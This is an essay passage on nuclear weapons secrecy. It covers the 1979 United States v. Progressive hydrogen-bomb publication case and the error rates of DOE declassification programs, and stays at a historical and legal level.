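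A more basic objection is that the Manhattan Project's scientists had never built a bomb either. They brought skills from neighboring fields, such as experimental physics, and acquired the rest within a few years. Shariati (2008), in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, argues more generally that newcomers who know the fundamentals of science can produce the missing knowledge themselves, though with some delay. He also denies that there is a permanent line between tacit and explicit knowledge, because a workshop trick becomes explicit once somebody publishes it. Machines can also take over skilled work. Dennis gives the example of a technique for copying DNA that once required a technician with "golden hands" and now needs only a machine and some training.

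Shariati was replying to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, which described how South African scientists understood the theory of a nuclear program in the 1950s but learned how to run one through contact with European and American laboratories. He feared that restricting such training would also lead to censorship of books and journals, and he thought that reducing regional tensions would do more to prevent proliferation. He probably goes too far when he says that every sufficiently motivated country has succeeded. Iraq and Libya both tried and ended up without weapons, although war and diplomacy were major reasons.

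The objections are strong against the idea that losing the skill would keep nuclear weapons out of reach for good, an idea MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves qualified, but much weaker against the claim that the skill takes time to acquire. More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives tacit knowledge a smaller role, listing its erosion as one of several things that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the loss of materials and institutions.

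### Where secrecy still buys time

Secrecy now does little to delay a newcomer from working out the general idea of a first fission weapon, or even a rough design. The Livermore physicists took longer than the one year that the Smyth Report's benchmark gave a college laboratory, but they used only about a fifth of the labor it allowed, and in the 1960s they already had far more to read than anyone had in 1945. There is still a case for withholding a finished design, since it would spare a reader the years of searching and the mistakes.

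Above all, the newcomers lacked a way to know whether they were right. Livermore's reviewers could check the design against secret computer programs, which weapon designers had refined with the results of real tests. Publishing those programs or results, or letting an insider confirm an outsider's guess, would save a rival much more work than another account of how fission weapons function. Publishing the withheld bibliography would help less, but it would still show a rival which public sources to trust.

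The centrifuge and SILEX cases suggest that secrecy can also delay the production of nuclear material, the largest and most expensive part of the work. A leaked plan is more useful to engineers who have run a plant, and they can get a lot from even a few details they were missing. Governments therefore have reason to watch who hires former weapon scientists as well as what appears in print. Iran, for example, seems to have brought in one from the former Soviet Union.

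In all these areas the protection is temporary. The Senate committee behind the 1946 Act wrote that it "grows weaker day by day", and in 1997 DOE judged that secrecy could delay a country's first weapon but not prevent it. The delay is probably longer for hydrogen bombs. Dobson and his colleagues considered their fission design credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. When the journalist Howard Morland pieced together an explanation of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government went to court to stop him from publishing it.

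## The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb article, 1979

Morland was writing for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, had asked him for an article on the secrecy around American nuclear weapons production. Day and Morland thought most people knew too little about the weapons to argue about them, and they hoped explaining one would help the cause of disarmament.

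Morland had a degree in economics, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and had no security clearance. Over about six months he read public sources and, with DOE's permission, visited weapon plants and interviewed government employees. He usually told people who he was and what he was writing. In October 1978 he got Representative Ronald Dellums to send DOE some questions about plutonium production, and DOE classified the questions. Somebody may have accidentally revealed a secret in an interview, but the House Committee on Government Operations noted that the government never argued that Morland had access to classified information or that anyone had stolen any.

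Morland's article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Later in 1979, DOE declassified the basic principle in a single sentence: in a hydrogen bomb, radiation from a fission explosive can be contained and used to compress and ignite a physically separate component that holds fusion fuel. The article went into more detail than that sentence, and DOE said that any elaboration of the sentence would be classified.

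### From the draft to the restraining order

Day sent drafts to outside readers. One of them, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a professor of political science there. For years, Rathjens had challenged his students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. He urged the magazine not to publish the article, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to DOE.

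The magazine itself also sent DOE a copy on February 27, 1979, with a letter from Day asking the department to verify the article's technical accuracy. The no-comment rule forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or correct what appears in public, so officials could hardly do that. DOE's director of classification and Assistant Secretary Duane Sewell decided that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data at the Secret level.

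Robert Warren, the federal judge who later heard the case, recounted the next steps in his findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). DOE's general counsel telephoned the editors on March 1 and told them that publication would injure the United States and give other nations an advantage. Sewell met them the next day. He said DOE didn't want to stop the whole article and offered to help rewrite the secret parts so that they would no longer be classified. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish everything unless the government promptly got a court order.

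The government sued the next day. The judge in Madison withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Warren in Milwaukee. On March 9 Warren issued a temporary restraining order, saying he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

Most of the press was unsympathetic to the magazine. *The Washington Post* called the case "a real First Amendment loser" and advised the editors to forget about publishing. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the secret Pentagon Papers on American decisions in Vietnam, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret. Many journalists feared that the magazine would lose and weaken press freedom for everyone.

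Warren decided the case on sworn written statements, so neither side could cross-examine the other's experts. He considered appointing a panel of independent experts but concluded that it would only add opinions. Part of the argument took place in a closed hearing. To attend, Morland and the editors would have had to accept security clearances and sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances, but then couldn't tell their clients what they had heard. As a result, Morland had to defend his article without knowing much of the case against it.

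### The government's case

The government claimed that the article contained a core of information that nobody had ever published. It also claimed that public information can become secret when someone combines it, if the combination threatens immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Classification officers call such a combination a compilation. Under this second claim, the article could be secret even if it contained no new facts.

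The best evidence for the first claim came from Hans Bethe, who swore that sizeable portions of Morland's text described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. He said that the public literature didn't reveal these concepts, and he didn't believe that scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew them. It was hard to dismiss Bethe as an official protecting his department, because his own 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb, which the AEC had censored, argued for reconsidering the weapon.

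For the second claim, the government argued that guessing a secret is different from knowing it. Its lawyers conceded that some of the Restricted Data was available in "unrelated and scattered public sources", but said that nobody had published a correct description of the type of design the United States used. They cited a 1975 appeals court decision, *Knopf v. Colby*, which held that a leak doesn't put a secret in the public domain, because readers know that unofficial reports may be wrong. They also cited a 1978 case about the government's files on the assassination of Martin Luther King. A researcher had argued that the deleted names were public because he could work out many of them. The court disagreed, saying that an expert's ability to piece information together doesn't make the result public.

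The government also had a statute, which it had lacked in the Pentagon Papers case. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act's "reason to believe" offence and the clause that lets courts issue injunctions. Its lawyers argued that Congress had already judged disclosures of Restricted Data dangerous and that the court should defer to that judgment. In a footnote, they added that it made no difference if parts of the article were Morland's original work, because the information was "classified at birth".

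The Secretaries of State and Defense said under oath that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. The government claimed that publishing the article would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner. It didn't claim that the article would certainly give any country a bomb, or that it would cause a war.

### The magazine's case

The magazine's lawyers relied on the First Amendment, under which courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. They accepted that freedom of the press has limits, but argued that the government's case rested on conjecture and that the country was at peace.

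They then argued that there was no secret to protect. Theodore Postol, who worked at DOE's Argonne laboratory near Chicago, swore that any competent physicist could derive the article's information from an encyclopedia entry on the hydrogen bomb by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore, unexpectedly sided with the magazine and disputed the government's technical arguments. He had once evaluated the designs of 29 thermonuclear devices for a series of tests, and had been trying for years to get part of the subject declassified because civilian fusion research needed it.

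Postol's claim is hard to judge because someone who already knows the answer will find it in an encyclopedia much more easily than someone who doesn't. Rathjens's students had failed to find it, but they studied under a political scientist, so their failure doesn't reveal much about what competent physicists could find. The Livermore newcomers of the 1960s are a better comparison, and they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test. But a credible design requires far more than the general explanation in Morland's article.

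The magazine's most useful precedent was the case of a man named Heine, who had sent Nazi Germany reports on the American aircraft industry around 1940. He compiled them from magazines, catalogues, conversations with factory employees and a visit to the New York World's Fair. In 1945 an appeals court overturned his espionage conviction because his sources were open to anyone who would "find, sift and collate" them. By that reasoning, the magazine could also lawfully compile public facts. The weakness of this argument is that Heine's judges were interpreting the Espionage Act, while the Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" and makes no exception for published facts.

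The lawyers also argued that Congress had gone too far by restricting everything that fit the definition, regardless of its origin or availability, and that citizens had no fair way to know which facts were still Restricted Data. They pointed out that the Act forbids a person to communicate, transmit or disclose such data but does not mention publishing.

Finally, they argued that publication would do good. Knoll said he was "totally convinced" that it would benefit the country by showing that security didn't lie in "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". Morland said citizens needed the information to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons.

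Knoll's argument is better than Morland's. A citizen can take a sensible position on the number of warheads without knowing how they work inside. But printing the supposed secret was the best evidence the article could offer that official secrecy is an illusion, and a version rewritten with DOE's help would have suggested the opposite.

### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

To get an injunction, the government had to show that the article would do harm, and it would do much more harm if it was accurate. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense and a former weapons scientist, therefore swore in a public affidavit that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon. Jack Rosengren, a DOE consultant, swore that it went "far beyond any other publication" in identifying the design used in American weapons.

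Until then, a foreign physicist would have had little reason to trust the article. Morland was a journalist who had taken a handful of science courses, and many others had published guesses. Brown and Rosengren provided assurance that his explanation was right, an assurance the Livermore newcomers had lacked about their own design.

Livermore physicists Kidder and Hugh DeWitt and four Argonne scientists later made this point to Congress. The House committee agreed, writing that the affidavits should apparently have been secret and that releasing them was "a serious breach of security". Sewell had told a newspaper reporter in October 1979 that DOE and the Justice Department had found that Rosengren's affidavit was unclassified.

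The four Argonne scientists, including Postol, had first complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn on April 25, 1979. DOE classified the letter. *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it in full that June, but DOE kept it classified until March 19, 1980, the day before a House hearing on the case.

Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first person whose entry the Department of Energy classified.

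Officials could have limited the damage by sealing Brown's and Rosengren's affidavits, as they did many others. But the lawsuit itself suggested that the article was accurate, because a government doesn't usually go to court over nonsense. If officials had said nothing, the article would have appeared as one more unofficial theory, though an accurate one. It's hard to say whether suing or staying silent would have helped a foreign weapons program more. The committee asked why the government had abandoned its usual silence and never got a proper answer.

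### Warren's ruling

Warren announced his decision on March 26. He was reluctant to issue an injunction and first offered the two sides mediation. A panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge would have had ten days to discuss the disputed passages. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested the idea and warned that similar conflicts might arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. The mediation never took place, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial.

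He believed that no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* instead lists the injunction among the few of its kind. Courts had already briefly halted publication of the Pentagon Papers.

Warren compared two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but someone could later correct a judge's error or repeal a bad law. If he wrongly let it publish, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. Warren called this difference the "disparity of risk".

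The judge was right that publication is irreversible, and a judge who is unsure has good reason to prefer the mistake that can be undone. But he compared the worst imaginable result of publishing with the ordinary result of suppression, and never estimated how likely annihilation was. His own findings suggest it was very unlikely. He wrote that the article was probably not a "do-it-yourself" guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and many talented people. The danger he found was that the article might help a "medium size nation" move faster by avoiding blind alleys.

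Warren used an example from the 1930s to show how much a simple idea can matter. French physicists had overlooked part of how a chain reaction multiplies, and nobody noticed for about a year. If Morland's article would have saved some country a similar amount of time, the harm was serious, but the court was protecting only a year's delay. Unless the harm must reach some threshold of probability, the disparity of risk would justify suppressing almost any technical writing about nuclear weapons.

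Warren also argued that the secret couldn't be as easy to find as the magazine claimed, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. But only six countries had exploded a nuclear device of any kind by 1979, which weakens his argument. Specialists also didn't seem to regard the hydrogen bomb as a separate problem. The House committee cited a survey of six major studies of nuclear proliferation published since 1974, none of which had a chapter on the hydrogen bomb. Specialists may have thought that most of the harm was done once a country had fission bombs.

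In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Warren distinguished that case on three grounds: the papers contained historical information that was three to twenty years old, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied.

The second ground misdescribes the case. Justice Byron White wrote that he was "confident" that disclosure would do substantial damage to public interests, but he still voted for the newspapers, partly because Congress hadn't authorized an injunction.

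That makes Warren's third ground his best one, since Congress had authorized injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act. The magazine answered that White had required authorization to be "express and appropriately limited", and that the Act was neither because it covered all data on a subject and did not mention publication. Warren held in a few sentences that the Act was neither vague nor too broad and that disclosing includes publishing in a magazine. He cited nothing from the Act's history, and two law professors who had studied that history in 1973 had found nothing in it on the question. Warren then weakened his distinction by adding that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute.

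Without a statute, the government had to show, under Justice Potter Stewart's test, that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Warren held that it would, by accelerating other countries' programs. But a country that read the article in 1979 would still have needed to build the bomb, so the damage was hardly immediate. Justice William Brennan had also rejected claims that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm, and several of Warren's central findings use "could".

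He also compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, the standard example of something a government may block before publication. He reasoned that a nuclear war could now begin without warning. That is true of countries that already have the weapons. An enemy can sink a troopship within days of reading when it sails, but a country without nuclear weapons would need years to build one from a design.

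The Act applied only if Morland and the editors had reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Warren found that they did, but explained this only by referring to his extensive reading of the documents. He also worded the test a little differently, asking whether they had reason to believe that publication would do harm or help a foreign nation. That is easier to show than a belief about what a particular reader will do with the data.

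Knoll's sincere belief that the article would help the country evidently didn't matter. The findings record that officials told the editors twice, on March 1 and 2, that publication would give other nations an advantage. If those warnings were what gave the editors reason to believe this, the government can create this part of the offence by telephoning an author with a warning. An author who hears nothing from DOE would then be safer than one who asks for its opinion, which would discourage the consultation DOE wants.

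### The June ruling and the end of the case

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. A researcher had found two weapon reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where they had sat for several years after officials declassified them by mistake. The government agreed in writing that one of the reports revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive* also submitted recent articles from the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and the magazine *Fusion*.

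Warren refused on June 15. He held that an official's mistake doesn't put a document in the public domain, and that the government may protect information it has already released if releasing it again would be dangerous. He couldn't tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as speculation, and saw a marked difference between identifying the necessary concepts and "merely mentioning numerous concepts" that might or might not matter.

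This ruling was narrower than the March one. Warren said that two of the three concepts might have been public all along, and that he had granted the injunction because the third had not been. He found that only Morland had described all three accurately and together.

The magazine's request for a quick appeal hearing failed. On July 2 the Supreme Court declined to order one because the magazine had forfeited any right to it through its own delays. Morland and the editors learned only from the courts that their lawyers had given up that right. The government also argued more broadly that the First Amendment doesn't protect technical data at all. If the judges had accepted this argument, the government could presumably have restrained engineering textbooks without meeting any special test.

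The appeals court heard the case on September 13, but by then a letter from Hansen had made the case pointless. On August 27 he had written at length about hydrogen bomb design to members of Congress and sent copies to several newspapers. He hadn't seen Morland's article and his own design was not as good, but according to the House committee the letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data. On September 15 the government got a restraining order against *The Daily Californian*, which was about to print the letter. This was a second lawsuit over Restricted Data, though Quist knew only of the first. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, published the letter. Officials hadn't known the paper had a copy.

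On September 17 the Justice Department dropped both cases as moot, meaning a court had nothing left to decide. The appeals court dismissed the appeal on October 1, and its published decision, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979), gives no reasons. Morland's article came out in the November issue.

A month later Morland printed corrections to his article, which Warren had twice described as accurate. Some of the corrections came from one of the Los Alamos reports and from Hansen's letter, both of which had come to light during the case.

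The two sides reached a final settlement in September 1980. The government promised not to prosecute anyone, and the court released about 95 percent of the evidence it had kept secret. The magazine had to pay its own legal expenses of about $250,000. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record.

### Why the ruling binds no other court

Lawyers can still cite Warren's opinion because it remains on the record, but no judge has to follow it. American trial courts don't bind one another. An appeals court or the Supreme Court could have made his reasoning binding, but neither reviewed it. The injunction was also preliminary, so Warren had to find only that the government was likely to win, and he did so on written evidence that nobody had tested by cross-examination.

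Judge Warren never discussed the born-secret rule by name. The House committee thought he had arguably accepted it tacitly, since he upheld the Act and treated a private person's work as Restricted Data. But he required the government to prove grave harm, and found that it had. His ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that the government may suppress private information merely because it fits the definition of Restricted Data.

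### Later judgments of the case

In June 1980, DOE told Congress that courts had enforced the Act in both cases but that "unfortunate factual developments" had defeated the government's efforts. It thought the born-secret rule was as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been in 1946, and opposed any major change to the law. DOE had some grounds for saying that the Act worked as a legal mechanism, since the injunction held for about six months and the magazine obeyed it throughout, but the Act failed to keep the secret.

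Representative Paul McCloskey called the law "illusory". At a hearing in March 1980 he asked Eric Fygi, a DOE lawyer, whether the threat of using the law was now a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi said that "may very well be true". He denied that DOE had a deliberate policy of frightening people into silence but conceded that this might be the result. This fits the earlier history, in which the centrifuge companies stopped work when the AEC asked them to and *The Progressive* showed how much trouble a single refusal could cause.

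The House committee withheld judgment on the case because the newly released court documents hadn't arrived before its deadline, but it said its inquiry cast doubt on the fitness and fairness of classification practices. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who often represented the press, had told the committee that Congress should exempt widely known information from the Act, whether or not an official had declassified it, but Congress did not change the Act.

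*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), a book by the four Argonne scientists, presents the case as a then unprecedented attempt to stop a journalist from publishing a design he had gathered from unclassified materials. The scientists were participants, since Postol had sworn an affidavit for the magazine, and their description takes the magazine's side on the main disputed fact, whether the material was unclassified. They considered the case a legal victory for no one, which is fair, because the government failed to keep its secret and the press got no ruling that would protect other magazines in the future.

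Morland thought the article contributed to the antinuclear activism of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and through it to the closing of a weapons plant near Denver. The movement had many other causes, and much of the article's fame came from the government's attempt to suppress it.

The proliferation that the government feared hasn't clearly happened. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, but experts dispute whether they succeeded. Nobody seems to have shown that either country learned anything from *The Progressive*. This counts against Warren's prediction of direct and immediate damage, but it doesn't prove that the article was harmless, because countries don't disclose which sources their weapon designers used.

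### What a compilation adds

The House committee read Warren as holding that the way Morland had compiled his information mattered, and the individual pieces did not. That reading is probably too strong, because although Warren stressed the skill it took to recognize relevant information and guess correctly, he also found in both rulings that the article contained something new. No court has upheld an injunction against a private author for combining facts that were all public.

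The reasoning behind the compilation argument is nevertheless sound. If designing a device requires answering ten questions, and the open literature offers two plausible answers to each, a reader faces 1,024 possible combinations, only one of which is right. An author who prints the right one adds no new fact, since all twenty answers were already public, but saves the reader a great deal of work. A good physicist could rule out many combinations by calculation, so the real saving would be smaller.

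The article helps readers only if they have some reason to trust its author. Otherwise it is just another of the 1,024 possibilities. A compilation by an unknown journalist is therefore much less useful to a weapons program than the same text with the Secretary of Defense's sworn statement attached. DOE's one-sentence declassification also officially confirmed the basic idea, but it gave no details. McMahon's first bill drew a similar line between results and techniques.

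A compilation is also hard to suppress because its sources remain available. Hansen did much of the same work as Morland, independently and in his spare time. An injunction against one author delays a rival only until someone else finishes the same search, and the publicity from a lawsuit encourages people to try.

The argument is hardest to apply fairly to authors. Someone who combines public facts about a weapon can't know whether the result is correct, and so can't know whether the government would consider it dangerous. Government employees and contractors can ask a classification officer, because they have agreed to let the government review their writing. A private author who asks may get no answer, as Day found when he requested a technical check and the government sued instead.

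## Reviewing millions of documents: error rates from 1971 to the present

The weapon reports that *The Progressive* cited in June 1979 had reached the open shelves at Los Alamos because of a declassification program. Between 1971 and 1978, the AEC and its successors reviewed about 2,782,000 classified documents, mostly from inactive files, and declassified about 1,457,000 of them, or 52 percent. According to Quist, the Pentagon Papers affair prompted the review. The AEC's classification staff wanted to be sure the agency wasn't keeping documents secret for no reason.

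A reviewer can make a mistake by releasing a secret or by withholding something harmless. Officials have counted wrongly released documents far more often than wrongly withheld ones. Anyone may find a released document in a library, but hardly anyone can see a harmless document in a vault and object that it should be public.

### One minute per document

The AEC normally required two reviews before it declassified a document, but this program required only one. Teams met at the main AEC sites, and their members changed during the longer sessions. Most members were technical experts who didn't necessarily know much about classification, and they sometimes judged documents outside their own fields.

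At Los Alamos in January and February 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days and declassified 234,315 of them. If everyone worked all 33 days and only one person looked at each document, each reviewer handled about 470 documents a day, or about one per minute in an eight-hour day without breaks. If they had weekends off, they worked about 24 days, and each reviewer handled about 650 documents a day, at roughly 45 seconds each.

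A reviewer can read a one-page letter about a delivery in a minute but not a technical report, so the reviewers must have judged many reports by their titles and a quick look inside. In 1947 the AEC's reviewers had averaged about ten documents each for the year.

An example with invented numbers shows what the missing second review could do. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 documents contain real secrets, and a reviewer misses one secret in five and wrongly withholds one harmless document in ten. One review then releases 1,000 secret documents and withholds 9,500 harmless ones. If two independent reviewers must both agree to release a document, 200 secret documents are released and 18,050 harmless ones are withheld. The second review prevents 800 wrongful releases but withholds 8,550 more harmless documents. In practice the gain in security would be smaller, because two physicists with the same training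 tend to miss the same things.

### The library finds

In May 1978 a user without a security clearance found a mistakenly declassified report with significant weapon design information in the unclassified section of the Los Alamos library. DOE then rechecked about 2,000 declassified weapon reports, chosen by title, and reclassified about 100. A year later the same person, now looking for evidence for the *Progressive* lawsuit on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union, found another such report. DOE's check had evidently failed to remove it from the shelves.

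GAO, the audit office of Congress, investigated and reported in *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) that one very sensitive document had been open to the public from July 1975 until May 1979, with no record of who read or copied it. An expert who had taken part in the review testified that declassifying one document was the most serious security breach since World War II, according to GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979). GAO added that DOE didn't seem to be trying to get one highly sensitive document back quickly.

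Some of the errors were filing mistakes rather than misjudgments about what was secret. When staff searched the library's open shelves document by document, they found 14 reports, still clearly marked as classified, that clerks had put there by mistake.

GAO's report is also the source of an often repeated 6 percent error rate for Los Alamos, but the figure comes from a recheck by laboratory officials, not a sample drawn by the auditors. According to a footnote in Quist, the laboratory had sent about 30 boxes of documents declassified in 1973 to the National Archives, where a private historian became worried about some of them. The officials rechecked about two-thirds of the documents and found that about 6 percent should never have been declassified. Headquarters reportedly learned of this in 1975, three years before the first library find.

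DOE itself estimated an error rate of 1 to 3 percent for the whole program, which amounts to many documents when millions are reviewed.

| Assumed error rate | Wrongly released at Los Alamos in 1973 | Wrongly released in the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,300 | 14,600 |
| 3% | 7,000 | 43,700 |
| 6% | 14,100 | 87,400 |

The 6 percent rate is probably too high for the program as a whole, because the laboratory rechecked boxes in which someone had already noticed a problem, and because a weapons laboratory held more weapon secrets than most AEC sites did. A weakness of DOE's lower estimate is that the department was checking its own work. None of these rates measures the harm the errors did, since one detailed design report could do more harm than a thousand memos that mention a classified number.

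### Closing 1.4 million documents again

In 1979 DOE decided to recheck every document the program had declassified and to protect each one as if its old classification still applied until the recheck was done. If the true error rate was 1 percent, DOE withheld 99 properly released documents for every one it needed to recover, and if the rate was 3 percent, it withheld about 32.

The immediate recheck covered only the 36,000 or so documents for which DOE had issued a notice of declassification. The other 1.4 million or so would be rechecked only when somebody needed them. In December 1993, during a drive for openness under President Clinton, DOE decided that it could open these documents after one new review, because it counted the 1970s review as the first. Quist doubts that the earlier review should have counted, because many of the reviewers lacked classification expertise.

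The program's reviewers also kept about 1,325,000 documents secret, and nobody seems to have measured how many of those were harmless. If even 10 percent were, the reviewers would have wrongly withheld 132,500 documents, more than the highest estimate of wrongful releases.

### The page-by-page search

The next wave of errors came from agencies that had little to do with nuclear weapons. President Clinton's Executive Order 12958, which took effect in 1995, required agencies to declassify most historically valuable records once they were 25 years old. Some agencies released hundreds of thousands of pages at a time after checking only a sample. The order didn't apply to Restricted Data, but files from the State Department or the armed forces sometimes contained nuclear documents.

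In October 1998 Congress passed the Kyl-Lott amendment. It required reviewers to check historical records page by page for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, unless the records were "highly unlikely" to contain any. DOE also began searching records already open to the public at the National Archives.

In its first report to Congress, the Department of Energy (1999) said it had audited about 948,000 pages released by other agencies and found about 14,890 pages of documents containing classified nuclear information. It had also stopped the release of another 22,500 pages. The classified documents came from five groups of files, and in four of these at least some documents were correctly marked as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. A clerk looking for those words would have caught the marked documents, so their release was a failure to look at the pages rather than a failure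 to tell science from weapon design.

The department sent Congress further reports every few months. Aftergood (2006), who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, summarized the 19th report, and covered the 22nd in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006). The running total comes from *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006), and the figures for the 25th report come from the Department of Energy.

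| Report | Pages examined | Restricted Data pages | Formerly Restricted Data pages | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1999) | 948,000 | 14,890 for both together | | 1 in 64 |
| 19th (2005) | over 150,000 | 16 | 99 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 22nd (2006) | over 465,000 | 736 for both together | | 1 in 630 |
| 25th (2007) | 4,031,160 | 339 | 854 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Total to August 2006 | 204 million | 2,314 | 4,326 | 1 in 31,000 |

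The rates differ so much partly because the department counted in different ways. The running total of 6,640 pages is smaller than the 14,890 in the first report alone. The department may have counted every page of an affected document for the first report, while for later ones it counted only the pages with secrets on them. In the 25th report, the affected documents had 9,191 pages, of which 1,193 contained nuclear secrets.

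The reviewers also can't have read 204 million pages closely. By February 2000 the Department of Energy (2000) had audited about 52 million pages. It had 15 reviewers at the National Archives in January 1999 and later 44. Even if all 44 had worked for a full year, each would have had to review about ten pages a minute to reach that total. They probably examined some boxes page by page and ruled out many others after a quick survey.

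### What the search prevented and what it cost

The search had cost nearly $22 million by August 2006, or about ten cents for each page examined. But Burr calculated that finding each classified page cost about $3,300. Counting only the pages with Restricted Data, the cost was about $9,500 each. Almost two-thirds of the classified pages were Formerly Restricted Data, and Aftergood wrote that the most common item was the location of an old weapon storage site.

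DOE justified the search by arguing that old weapon designs are simpler than modern ones and therefore easier to copy, and that official documents are worth more to a foreign program than other sources because readers can trust them. Both points are reasonable, and the *Progressive* lawsuit had shown how much official confirmation adds. In 1999, however, DOE had compelling evidence that a researcher had obtained and used the information in only one case, which concerned the deployment of weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s. Government Executive's *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified* (2000) reports Aftergood's view that the first report mattered more for its effect on declassification than on proliferation. Burr accepts that DOE had to recover design information but questions whether an adversary would have found so few pages among so many.

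The search also delayed historians' work. Burr and Larry Berman, a political scientist writing a biography of an admiral, found that Navy contractors were reviewing once-open files at the Navy's archive. Nearly all the records there from the 1960s onward had become unavailable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Barriers to Archival Access Stymie Historical Research*. Ten years after the search began, Berman and Burr (2009) wrote to the Navy about the problem. They had asked it to start with the files that researchers needed, as the National Archives had done, but the Navy refused because it had other declassification priorities.

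In 2006, while DOE was still removing old papers from the shelves, the US government posted captured Iraqi documents on a public website and later withdrew them. Archivists can often recover a paper document before many people have seen it, but copies of a document posted on the web may remain on computers all over the world.

### Withdrawing records that were harmless

The best measurement of excess secrecy comes from records that other agencies had withdrawn from the National Archives. Historians complained about these withdrawals early in 2006. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification under the executive order, counted at least 25,315 records withdrawn in ten efforts and examined a sample of 1,353. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) concluded that 64 percent clearly qualified as classified, 24 percent clearly didn't, and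 12 percent were questionable. If those shares hold for all the records, agencies wrongly withdrew about 6,100 and had doubtful grounds for withdrawing another 3,000.

The 24 percent can't fairly be compared directly with the 1 to 6 percent of the 1970s. The earlier rates are for documents that reviewers released, most of them obviously harmless, while the audit covered only records that someone had picked out as suspicious. The audit also excluded withdrawals of Restricted Data, so it doesn't measure how accurate DOE's nuclear reviewers were. It does show that trained officials looking for secrets can remove many historical records from public access.

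Some of the wrongful withdrawals were deliberate. The Central Intelligence Agency had withdrawn 3,147 records, many of them never classified, from 55 boxes of State Department files. It took the harmless ones so that nobody could tell which records it cared about. A gap in a file can point to a secret, much as missing journal articles had alerted Flerov in 1942. But removing harmless records made the remaining files less useful to historians, and the auditors warned that withdrawing a record can itself draw attention to it.

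Burr's examples show how inconsistent reviewers could be about nuclear information. During the 1960s and 1970s, secretaries of defense announced that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 Titan II missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. By 2006, Pentagon reviewers were deleting these numbers from old documents, including charts from a report the defense secretary had published in 1971. In a 1967 memo comparing American and Soviet forces, reviewers released more of the Soviet numbers, which had been sensitive intelligence, than of the American ones, which had been public all along. Burr filled many of the gaps from published reports. The Pentagon restored the 1971 charts in September 2006, after an appeal and embarrassing press coverage.

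The reviewers' incentives may explain much of this. Burr points out that nothing discourages officials from classifying information improperly. Releasing a weapon secret may cause a scandal, but deleting the number of missiles from a 1971 chart leads at worst to an appeal. The rules may also be at fault. Unredacted's *Annals of Overclassification* (2014), which found similar deletions eight years later, described "knee-jerk reactions" by defense reviewers, but its most likely explanation was that declassification guidance had become unreasonably strict since the 1990s.

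### Twenty errors in 12,170 documents

DOE's inspectors found a much lower error rate when they checked the department's own recent work. Between 2000 and 2005 they examined 12,170 documents at 34 offices and laboratories, and judged that 20 of them, or 0.16 percent, had the wrong classification. Most of the 20 were classified, but at the wrong level or in the wrong category. By then DOE had more than 300 classification guides, and it required reviewers to requalify every three years. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) described the system as largely successful.

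The 0.16 percent figure warrants caution. DOE has no complete inventory of its classified documents, so the inspectors couldn't draw a random sample, and at some sites local officials chose the documents for them. GAO also didn't check the inspectors' judgments, because it couldn't find anyone outside DOE with the necessary expertise.

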